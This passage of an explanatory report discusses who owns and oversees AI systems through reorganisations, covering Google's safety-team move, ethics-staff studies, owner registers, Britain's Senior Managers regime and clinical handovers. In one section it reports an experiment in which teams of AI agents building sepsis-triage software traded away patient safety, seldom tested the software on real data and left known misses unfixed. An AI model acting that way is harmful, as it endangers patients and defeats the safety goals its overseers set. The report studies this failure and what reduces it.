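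Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Much of the coverage, including Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's article, so these accounts do not independently confirm one another.

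The refused transfers suggest that some staff valued being close to the developers more than staying together. Managers had a reason to refuse, though, because each specialist who stayed behind would have taken knowledge away from the team. King's assurances also cover most of what the staff feared losing. Their weak point is enforcement, because if a DeepMind manager delays giving the team an early model, the team now has to complain to another division. Superalignment apparently received a small fraction of the specific amount its own company had publicly promised it.

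Google had argued for the opposite arrangement two years earlier. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said this and related changes would create clearer responsibility and accountability. Google has not explained why closeness mattered more in 2024 than in 2026. It may have learned something in between, or been solving a different problem each time. It is also unclear how many of the people who moved in 2024 were among the 90 who moved in 2026.

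Global affairs had housed an ethics team before. celebsover50's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), a copy of a Wired article, describes a small group called Responsible Innovation, which checked internal projects against Google's AI principles. By January 2024 the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. An employee asking who checked Google's AI projects would therefore have needed a different answer in 2023, 2024 and late 2026.

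The 2026 move was also part of a larger upheaval. In August, Demis Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and the company's long-serving chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left (Fortune, 2026). Some of the senior people who knew the responsibility team's work and might have defended its access therefore changed jobs or left within weeks of the team's own move. Several engineers told Fortune that they feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent company was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

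### What ethics staff lost in earlier reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) documented how reorganisation feels from inside a team. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave an outside view of ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and online seminars. The study predates the changes at OpenAI and Google from 2024 onwards, so it describes how companies worked before the current generation of safety teams.

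Ethics staff in the study seldom had the authority to require anything. They got changes made by persuading product managers, who controlled the time and money, so they depended on relationships. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, would find out which member of a product team had the most influence before deciding whom to invite when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, described having to contact engineers often enough to make progress without annoying them.

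Frequent reorganisation destroyed these relationships. When a company reshuffled a product team, ethics staff had to find a new ally. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not access knowledge that might have helped him do the job better and avoid repeating projects others had already tried. He thought managers tried to optimise the organisation chart through constant small experiments, much as they tested changes to a website.

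The evidence about reorganisation is thinner than the evidence about authority. Several participants mentioned reorganisations, but the detailed account comes from one intern, and interns know less about a company and have fewer contacts than permanent staff. The researchers inferred the link between his experience and the loss of relationships from what others had said about their work. The link is plausible and fits what Pollitt and Stark found about institutional memory in government, but the study did not compare companies that reorganised often with those that did not.

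Staff without formal authority also took on personal risk. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company, and left because he expected to discover a problem around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. His worry shows why the power to delay a release should come with a particular position, since a company that relies on one employee's courage loses that power when the employee resigns.

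A later study found that AI ethics workers had more formal procedures but little more authority. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so in the previous three years. Many were trying to turn their personal efforts into standard steps in a product's release, with shared documents and reusable tools. But they still lacked control over products and depended on informal relationships and senior managers' support. They made most progress when they presented a change as a response to regulation or an improvement in quality, which left little room for other concerns.

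Standard steps have an advantage in a reorganisation because a new product manager inherits the release process and any assessment it requires, whereas an understanding between two colleagues ends when one of them moves. Neither group of researchers tested this directly. A procedure can also become a formality after the people who cared about it have gone, like the routines that Stark found agencies following without knowing why.

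### Separate teams and embedded teams

People disagree about where to put checkers mostly because they disagree about which failure is more likely. Those who favour embedded teams, which work inside the group that builds the models, worry that outsiders will find problems too late. Those who favour separate teams worry that insiders will keep quiet about problems they find, or report them only to a manager who wants to launch.

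The interviews by Ali and colleagues provide good support for embedding. Participants had better experiences joining a project at the design stage, when the team could still change direction easily. When they arrived after the team had trained its model, everyone rushed to fix problems before launch. The engineers who built a model also knew the most about it. Some product teams tried to hand all ethical problems to the ethics staff, who could not solve them without the product teams.

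A separate team is also easy to avoid. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that a small team could not audit every product. Even formal auditors may have little effect. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

The first argument against embedding checkers in product teams concerns incentives. Companies in the study judged teams by measures such as revenue or the number of users, and rewarded people for meeting launch dates. An embedded checker who shares those targets hurts her own chance of a bonus whenever she asks for a delay. She may also come to see the product as her colleagues do, and people who are responsible for a product may sincerely fail to see its faults. Siva, who worked at one of these companies,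 told the researchers that it was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, but academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

A separate team can compare products, apply one standard to all of them and take a concern to senior executives without going through the developers. But it is still not independent of the company. Google's global affairs division exists partly to persuade governments, and a test result showing that a model could help to make a weapon is awkward for people arguing against a new law. A team placed there may face less pressure to launch products but more pressure to present the company well.

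Google's critics overlook an argument in its favour. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff were most persuasive when they could point to regulation. A team that sits beside the people who deal with regulators will know earlier what the law is about to require, and may be able to use that knowledge to persuade a reluctant product manager. This would strengthen the team on matters the law covers, but may help less with its research on chatbots' psychological effects on users where those are less regulated.

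In *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Ali favours a formal process that some companies already use. A product team completes an impact assessment early on, and the ethics team reviews it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as advising on bail, and could treat some groups unfairly, ethics staff join the project from start to finish. This gives them the authority to work alongside the developers. Ali also wants ethics staff to be able to require fixes before release, and wants companies to reward product teams that cooperate. She recognises that the process can become box-ticking, with teams recording the steps they were willing to take and ignoring harder questions.

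With this approach, a company doesn't have to choose between the two positions, because checkers can work beside developers every day while someone else sets their pay and hears their objections. A move between divisions should also matter less, because the team's rights come from the release process rather than its place in the company. The rules need to cover early access, a required approval, and a way to appeal past the executive in charge. OpenAI's July arrangement places its testers close to research, while Google's separates its team from the developers. In their public statements about the changes, neither company explains who may overrule the team or whether anyone records such decisions.

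No study has compared the results of separate and embedded teams across AI companies, for instance by counting the dangerous faults each kind found before release. The arguments on both sides rest on interviews and reasoning about incentives.

### What outsiders cannot observe

Almost everything the public knows about these teams comes from company announcements, resignations and leaks. Outsiders learned that Superalignment had not received all the computing power it was promised only because people who knew the team spoke to journalists around the time it closed. The public could not have checked this while OpenAI was supposed to be keeping that promise, and it cannot check King's assurances about access and computing at Google.

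Outsiders normally can't see when managers overrule an objection. If a testing lead asked for two more weeks and got two days, the model's published safety report may look the same as it would have with the full two weeks. Outsiders may not hear about successes either, because a company has little reason to publicise a fault that a team persuaded developers to fix months before release. GPT-6.1 Astra became known because OpenAI had planned a release and then cancelled it. Without a count of unpublicised delays and refusals, nobody outside can tell whether that decision was typical.

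People who resign in protest have more reason to talk to journalists than satisfied colleagues do, so news coverage probably overstates how bad things are. Fear and legal agreements have the opposite effect, because they discourage people from speaking. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Some who agreed were worried about being identified, and the researchers concealed the names of interviewees' employers. Readers therefore cannot match an account of three bosses in three months to a company, or find out whether that company has since changed.

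To judge whether moving a team weakened it, an outsider would need to know how long its testers had with each model before and after the move, how many objections they raised, and how many of those objections changed a release. The public doesn't have this information, though some officials may be able to see more, since OpenAI has made agreements with state attorneys general.

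## Naming owners and keeping the register current

Seven months after the merger, the benefits agency's register of AI systems and their owners was still out of date. Whether a register stays current through a reorganisation depends on what the organisation writes in the owner column and whether anything prompts someone to correct it.

### A person, a post or a team

The owner column can hold a person's name, a job title or a team name. A named person is the easiest to question because colleagues can phone them directly. But checking the register against the payroll catches owners who resign and misses those who change jobs within the organisation.

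If the register lists owners by job title, it doesn't need editing during ordinary turnover. But a post can stand empty, as the agency's claims-checking post did from April to July, and a merger can leave two people with the same title. Even when the entry is correct, a new holder may not know that the job includes responsibility for the system.

A team named as owner outlasts any one member, but no particular person has to reply when a regulator writes to it. Managers may also give an old team's name to a new group that does different work.

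| Entry in the register | What it survives | How a reorganisation breaks it | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | New titles and team names | She changes jobs but stays on the payroll | Ask her whether she still accepts |
| Post | Ordinary turnover | The post disappears, stands empty or has two holders | Compare it with the current organisation chart |
| Team | The loss of one member | Managers abolish the team or reuse its name | Ask which member answers for the system |

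Naming both a person and a post in each entry works better than naming either alone, because software can spot the mismatch overnight when the person no longer holds the post. British financial regulation has combined people with posts in this way for a decade.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

The British government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, when confidence in supervision was low after the financial crisis, and later extended it to most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run it jointly.

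The regulators define a set of senior management functions, such as chief executive or head of risk, and a firm normally needs their approval before appointing anyone to one. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes the parts of the business they answer for. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that a firm has to allocate, and each should go to the most senior person who manages that area. Banks and larger firms also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how the managers' responsibilities and reporting lines fit together. A gap between two managers is hard to see in either one's statement but should show up on the map.

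The duty of responsibility gives these documents legal force. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Suppose a bank merges two lending departments, and its AI scoring model then starts to reject applicants unlawfully. The regulator can look up who was responsible for lending at the time and ask what she did about the rising complaints. She can defend herself by showing that she acted reasonably, but not by claiming that someone else was responsible for lending.

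The regime also lets a stand-in do a senior manager's job for 12 weeks without approval when the manager leaves unexpectedly. A law firm's guide, *the senior managers and certification regime* (2025), explains that the stand-in cannot hold the prescribed responsibilities. The regulated firm has to give those to other senior managers already in post, whom the regulators have already vetted.

Most of the evidence on the regime's effects is opinion. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), respondents to a 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that the regime was effective. Many of them were firms it governs, which know it well but have reasons to avoid criticising their regulator. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 more responses, from banks, insurers, trade associations, consumer representatives and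 others. Several firms reported that the regime deters recruits from abroad, particularly Americans. That suggests managers take the personal risk seriously, but it doesn't show that they run their firms better. The Treasury did not compare firms' conduct before and after 2016.

The latest reforms loosen the rules that matter most in a reorganisation. Firms told the Treasury that it was disproportionate to update a statement for a change of reporting line, a temporary delegation or interim cover. Even these small changes can separate a system from its owner. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to notify the regulators of changes to statements and maps, and if several changes occur in that time, they need to send only the latest version.

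Suppose responsibility for lending passes from one manager to a second in January and to a third in May. The regulators may receive only the third manager's statement. If a fault began in March, they have to rely on the firm's own records to learn that the second manager was in charge. Firms must still keep a full record, so the information should exist. Some respondents preferred to go on reporting changes as they happened, and warned the FCA that less frequent reporting could lead to missed deadlines and to statements that no longer matched the maps. The FCA went ahead with less frequent reporting. It also gave firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of a permanent or interim replacement, when previously they had to obtain approval within that time, and the stand-in can now continue until the regulators decide.

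EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) describes a second round of reforms, with proposals published on 22 October. For some senior posts, a firm would vet its own candidate and notify the regulators without waiting for approval. The duty of responsibility would remain. The regulators would also stop requiring firms to certify less senior staff whose work could cause serious harm. The FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9m a year, but it acknowledges that they could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable managers could be appointed.

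The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027, but they depend on legislation. The bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The government also plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the statute and leave them to the regulators. Some respondents warned the Treasury that with too few senior management functions, some risks would have no clear owner and the remaining managers would have too much responsibility.

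### Lists of models and lists of uses

The Senior Managers regime records what each person answers for, whereas an inventory starts with the systems. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks in guidance to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to make a specific party responsible for the firm-wide list. A similar list of retired code could have helped software engineers at Knight Capital. In Britain the PRA combines the two approaches. Under principles that took effect in 2024, it asks banks to make a senior manager responsible for how they manage the risks of their models.

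The US government lists its own uses of AI every year. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to do this, Congress wrote an inventory requirement into law in 2022, and White House guidance of April 2025 kept the annual exercise. The lists help outsiders see what agencies use AI for, but they are much less useful for finding a system's owner, because people change roles between updates.

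Suppose each system changes owner 1.5 times a year, at random moments, and the organisation corrects its list every January. The chance that an entry is still right *t* years after a correction is e^(−1.5*t*). By the end of December, only 22 per cent of entries are right, and on average over the year, 48 per cent are wrong. Correcting the list twice a year lowers that average to 30 per cent, which is still too high for anyone who urgently needs to stop a faulty system. Correcting each entry when the system changes owner works much better, but something has to report the change.

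### Working out who the owner should be

Facebook, now Meta, faced this problem with millions of files, database tables and software settings. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system the company built to suggest owners. Facebook defined an owner as the people who take responsibility for an item, whether one person, a team or an on-call rotation (a group whose members take turns dealing with problems). An item could have different owners for different purposes, so one person might review changes to a file while a rotation handled its failures.

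Ownesty drew on evidence such as owner notes already attached to some files and tables, and logs showing who had worked on a file or recently used an administrative tool on a database. Simple rules cut the thousands of possible owners to a shortlist of 3 to 100, which a machine-learning model then ranked. The engineers preferred models that people could follow, such as short decision trees, because whoever received a suggestion needed to know why it was made. For example, an engineer might learn that she would have been the suggested owner if she had touched the file in the past two days.

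A person then accepted or rejected the suggestion. Acceptance changed the official record, and both answers became examples from which the model could learn.

Ahlgren and colleagues described several problems they had not solved. The best candidate may have recently left the company, or several people may be equally suitable, which gives each a reason to point to the others. People also reject, delegate and escalate for reasons that don't appear in any log. Once staff start to rely on the suggestions, their behaviour changes, which changes the data the model learns from. The researchers thought a good system should account for past and planned reorganisations, but left this to future work. They published no figures on how often the suggestions were right.

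A more recent study, *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It tested AI agents that search a company's tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories for the people connected with its cloud resources, such as databases and servers rented from Amazon. The organisation studied did not use the standard owner labels. For 99 of 100 resources, the system proposed at least one person whom the records confirmed. A general-purpose AI agent without knowledge of the organisation did so for 89.

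The gap was wider for resources that did not already carry someone's name. The system found 117 people known to work directly on these resources, and the general-purpose agent found 47. Together they found 123, though both may have missed others. The researchers work for a security company, Sola Security, and tested its approach in one organisation. Their method is still useful for a register after a merger, because tickets and code changes keep accumulating even when nobody fills in an owner field.

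One of their rules, that a software account can never be an owner, would suit AI agents too. If an automated process created a resource, the search for an owner continues to the ticket or code change behind it and to the people named there.

Both systems identify the people who know most about something, but those people may have no authority over it. At the benefits agency, the search would probably have returned the analyst until she left, and then whoever had last edited the threshold. Neither could have stopped the model. A search like this should produce a shortlist from which a manager chooses the owner.

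### How many systems lack an owner

The longer new owners take to accept AI systems after the previous owners leave, the more systems have no owner at any given time. Suppose an organisation runs 400 AI systems, each of which changes owner 1.5 times a year, and a new owner takes 40 days on average to accept. Each system then has no owner for 1.5 × 40 = 60 days a year, or 16 per cent of the time, so about 66 systems have no owner on a typical day. If new owners accept within 10 days, the share falls to 4 per cent, or about 16 systems.

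The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and organisations will differ. Ahlgren and colleagues reported about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs at Facebook, or 0.3 changes per job per year. At that rate, a 40-day delay would leave 13 of 400 systems without an owner. Facebook was making a special effort to correct its records at the time, which raised the count, but the count also omits changes that nobody recorded.

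The average can also hide a few very long delays. Suppose nine new owners in ten accept after 5 days and the tenth takes 355. The average is still 40 days and 66 systems still have no owner, but most of those are ones nobody wants. Getting the nine quick owners to accept in one day would only reduce the number to 60. Making someone decide about the tenth system by day 20 would reduce it to 11. Managers who want fewer ownerless systems should therefore concentrate on the few that people keep refusing, which are probably also the oldest and least understood.

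Owners also change in clusters. A merger that moves 200 of the 400 owners on the same day leaves half the systems without an owner, even if the yearly average is good.

### A procedure for AI systems

The procedure below combines existing practices from finance and Facebook and applies them to AI systems. The time limits are suggestions, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Day | What happens |
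|---|---|
| 0 | The personnel system records a move, a departure or an abolished post. Software finds every AI system that lists the person or post. A senior manager, chosen in advance, becomes interim owner. |
| 3 | The interim owner looks at a shortlist drawn from work records and proposes one person. |
| 10 | The proposed owner has accepted or has refused in writing with a reason. Silence counts as a refusal. |
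| 15 | If nobody has accepted, the case goes to the lowest-ranking executive with authority over all the candidates, who appoints someone. |
| 20 | If there is still no owner, staff switch the system to a fallback that the organisation agreed when it launched the system. |

The trigger has to come from something people keep up to date for other reasons. At the benefits agency, a link from the personnel system to the register would have sent an alert in April. A system can also lose its owner without anyone changing jobs, as happened when the IT directorate took over the supplier's contract, so contract transfers and changes to who controls the off switch should start the procedure too. To catch what these triggers miss, the organisation can ask every owner twice a year whether they still accept ownership.

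The interim owner partly fills the gap, as the existing senior managers do in a British bank. This works only if the number of systems is manageable. One executive can look after 16 systems for ten days each, but with 66 she would be an owner in name only.

Before accepting a system, a new owner should have the working knowledge that comes with a proper handover and show that she can stop it, for example by pausing a test copy. A written refusal is also useful, because "I can't stop it" and "I have never heard of it" point to different faults. The second may mean that the shortlist was wrong.

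An organisation that cannot switch a system off on day 20 will learn to ignore the deadline, so it needs a fallback it can tolerate. If the benefits agency stopped its model without a replacement, wrong claims would go through unchecked. Staff could instead check a random sample of claims by hand. This would catch fewer errors than the model, but no one would wait six weeks because of a bad score. Agreeing on the fallback at launch is easier than during a merger.

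The register should also list every past owner, with the dates of acceptance and release, because a forum may want to know who was responsible in March, as in the example of the three lending managers.

To check the register's accuracy, an auditor could write to the listed owners of 40 systems chosen at random from the 400. If six don't accept responsibility, the auditor can estimate that about 60 systems lack an owner. The sample is small, so the real number could easily be half that or nearly double, but even 30 would justify checking the rest. The auditor should also look for systems missing from the register.

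### Owners without power

A named owner can become a convenient person to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame despite having had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases was the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

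The model's new owner at the benefits agency could not stop it at once and did not know of the promise to the ombudsman. If the register had named him, the ombudsman would have known whom to question, but the owner would have had no good answers. An organisation could meet every deadline in the procedure above and still fill its register with owners who lack this control and knowledge.

Thompson's excuses of ignorance and compulsion would protect such an owner, and the duty of responsibility's test of reasonable steps offers a similar safeguard. An organisation can go further and refuse to record as owner anyone who lacks the power to change or stop the system. Ownership would then pass up the hierarchy to the first person who has that power. At the benefits agency this might have been the head of the IT directorate, who would have had a strong reason to give the off switch back.

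If this rule passes ownership of every system up to a few executives, each will own dozens that she barely knows, which is the overload that some respondents to the Treasury feared. She can delegate ownership along with the authority it requires, and she has a reason to, because she would otherwise have to answer for the systems personally. In an organisation that has reorganised often, though, cautious staff may accept a system they can't control because refusing looks like making trouble. An auditor who occasionally asks owners to pause their systems as a drill would discover this without anyone having to complain.

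### Systems that several people share

Some systems seem to have no obvious single owner. The agency's rented language model, for example, came to serve both claims checking and the employment service. One person could reasonably answer for the supplier's contract, a second for claims checking and a third for employment claims. At Facebook, owners also varied by purpose. The FCA has guidance on when a firm may split a prescribed responsibility between managers.

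Dividing ownership by use works when each fault belongs to one use. It fails when a change made for one use causes a fault in another, for instance if an adjustment that suits employment claims makes the model misread benefit letters. Each owner can then show that their own part works. One of the owners, or a manager above them, therefore needs to answer for the whole system and have the power to overrule the others.

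An experiment with teams of AI agents supports this. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model, one of five from Anthropic. In one task they had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445 a patient.

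The teams sacrificed safety more often than the single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. The programmers on the teams kept to their own modules. They were less likely than the single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw it miss patients.

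The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling them all to report concerns to the project manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. Across all models, it raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. About three-quarters of that gain came from more testing, discovery of harm and attempts to fix it. The most reliable arrangement added a written statement of the safety goals for the whole system. On a second task, recommending news articles, the differences were smaller and the explanation fitted less well.

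The failed version, in which everyone was responsible, resembles a register that lists a team as the owner. The idea that people feel less responsible in a group came from research on humans, beginning with bystander studies in the 1960s, so there is some reason to expect human teams to respond in the same way.

There are also good reasons for doubt. The safety lead followed its instructions and had no bonus, reputation or manager to worry about. A human lead who rewrites a colleague's work before a launch may suffer for it later. The agents also had full authority, and the lead could open any file, whereas a human owner may have to wait a month for a board. Each team existed for a single task, and nobody reorganised it halfway through. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and other companies' agents may behave differently.

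The result applies more directly when the deployed system is a team of agents. Its owner could appoint a lead agent with a written safety goal, which, on this evidence, would probably reduce the number of faults that no agent handles. The register would still need a person's name, because the lead agent cannot be held accountable for its decisions.

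## Handing a system to a new owner

A proposed owner with ten days to accept an AI system has to learn how it behaves, what has gone wrong with it and what the organisation has promised about it. Organisations usually teach this by sending documents. Programmers have known for decades that documents are not enough. Hospitals have measured the effects of a method that seems to work better, though they use it for patients, not computer systems.

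### Why documents are not enough

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes two teams that worked on the same compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One team had written it, and the other wanted to adapt it to a different computer and a slightly larger programming language. The original team agreed to supply the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

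The new team still misread the design. In several major cases it ignored features described at length in the documents and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these mistakes immediately and suggested simple alternatives. With their advice, the new team built the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took it over without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

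Naur argued that programmers carry a "theory" of their program in their heads. Someone with this theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of the program deals with, justify its design, and find a good way to change it when the world changes. Finding that change depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought nobody could write such resemblances down as rules, just as nobody can write down how to recognise a face.

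The compiler story is an anecdote, and the original programmers were judging changes to their own design, so they may have been quick to see damage. It still suggests having the previous owner review the new owner's first few planned changes, which takes little effort. This review is probably more important for an AI model than for a compiler, because a programmer can read a compiler's code, but the only way to learn how a language model treats claimants' letters is to watch it handle many of them.

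Documents also go out of date quickly. In *Cognitive Tours* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey describes an evening of AI-assisted programming with more than 20 changes to a project, none of which were added to its written records. The next day an AI tool compared the project with its records and found that a new design decision contradicted one still listed as accepted. A colleague who joined that day would have read the opposite of what the code did. Even after the warning, Storey took some days to correct the records.

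In an earlier article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". Teams have always had some, but with AI-written code it can build up faster and is harder to notice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which Storey co-wrote, collects practitioners' views. They rebuild understanding mostly with old methods, such as pair programming, code review and walkthroughs. One source warned that a plausible explanation from an AI tool may not leave people with lasting understanding. The old methods work best with a colleague who already knows the system, and a reorganisation may have moved that colleague elsewhere.

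### What hospitals have measured

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, which gives researchers thousands of handovers to study. The best-measured method is I-PASS, which began as a method for residents, the qualified doctors still training in a specialty. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points and the one leaving corrects any mistakes.

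The mnemonic was only one of seven parts. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop, practised for an hour in role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors had their own training, then watched real handovers, assessed them on a standard form and gave feedback. A campaign with posters and a logo encouraged everyone to keep using the method.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Amy Starmer and colleagues, 2014) tested the whole I-PASS package in nine American and Canadian hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. Each hospital measured errors among child patients for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured again at the same time of year, so that seasonal illnesses would not distort the comparison. Nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident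 without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Down 23% |
| Harm from errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | Down 30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Handovers took almost exactly as long as before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in the hospitals could explain some of the fall in errors. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which fits the idea that better handovers reduced errors. But handovers improved at all nine hospitals, while error rates fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance. Because the hospitals introduced all seven parts at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered. An organisation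 that copies the mnemonic without the practice and observation may omit the parts that worked.

A larger follow-up by Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, covered 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. Outside mentors coached each hospital over 18 months. The share of observed handovers with a good spoken summary from the receiver rose from 31 to 83 per cent. Residents reported 47 per cent less harm from bad handovers, and the major cases they reported fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year.

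This evidence is weaker than the 2014 study's, because the residents reported the harms themselves and the hospitals had applied to take part. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no stake in the company did the analysis.

Lighter training has done less well. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomly divided 18 ward teams at a Vancouver hospital into two groups. One group got a 45-minute session on a different handover method, plus a fixed time and a quiet room for handovers. These teams handed over more patients, but reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8 per cent of those patients, against 4.1 per cent in the other group. Those were only 12 and 8 patients, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

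*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better 18 months after the I-PASS handover programme was introduced, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly. Training therefore seems to improve handovers more reliably than it improves patient outcomes.

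### When the doctor does not come back

A doctor taking over for the night needs to know enough to last until the previous doctor returns, usually the next day, and can often phone them with a question. The new owner of an AI system takes over for months or years, perhaps from someone who has left the organisation. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that hospitals have widely adopted I-PASS, a method for handing over patients, for changes of shift, but that whether its use lasts among experienced doctors and in other settings still needs study.

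Some medical handovers are closer to a change of owner, as when residents move to new wards at the end of a rotation and pass their patients to successors for good. Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, studied 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals. Patients who had been through such a change were more likely to die within 30 days. However, sicker patients stay longer and so are more likely to be in hospital when the residents change. The researchers found no significant difference between patients admitted in the two days before a change and those admitted on the same two days a fortnight later.

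*Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) dealt with the same difficulty by using the rotas of hospital doctors who work several days in a row and then take time off. A patient who arrives just before the doctor's last day will probably get a second doctor, while one who arrives a week earlier probably won't. Across 597,288 hospital stays, 10.6 per cent of patients in each group died within 30 days of discharge. Among the quarter of patients at greatest risk, 27.8 per cent of those likely to change doctors died, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others, or about one extra death for every hundred patients. The paper describes this last comparison as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

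The closest parallel is in clinics where residents see the same patients for years. *Patient Panel Handoffs for New Interns in Internal Medicine Residency Continuity Clinics* estimates that more than a million Americans get a new doctor every July because their old one has finished training. Only 34 per cent of internal medicine training programmes reported having a system for this handover, and 4 per cent assessed how well doctors did it. The paper cites earlier studies that found a more thorough handover improved care for selected high-risk patients, and a written task list led new doctors to complete more of the tasks.

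On this evidence, changing the responsible person does little measurable harm in ordinary cases but may do some harm in the most dangerous ones. Patients and AI systems differ in many ways, but an organisation with limited time for handovers could reasonably spend most of it on the systems that can do the most damage.

### What a bank must give a new manager

British financial regulation covers permanent changes directly. Under *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* in the FCA's rulebook, a firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager, from the day she starts, all the information she could reasonably expect to need to do the job effectively and within the rules. The same applies when a manager's responsibilities change, and to whoever supervises her. The firm must have a written policy on how it does this and keep records of the steps it took. The FCA's *SYSC 25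 Senior managers and certification regime* limits these duties to banks, larger insurers and the other firms under the regime's strictest tier.

Under the accompanying guidance, handover material should cover unresolved or possible rule breaches and any regulator's concerns that the firm has not settled. It should indicate what to deal with first, and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The firm should ask the outgoing manager to contribute, for example by preparing a handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

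Asking for opinions matters because a file of facts can leave out the most important thing its author knows. Under guidance like the FCA's, when the stand-in manager who opposed the Robodebt scheme gave the job back, Social Services should have asked for his opinion. The head of claims checking at the benefits agency would also have had to mention the promise to the ombudsman, who was the regulator's equivalent there and was still expecting a report.

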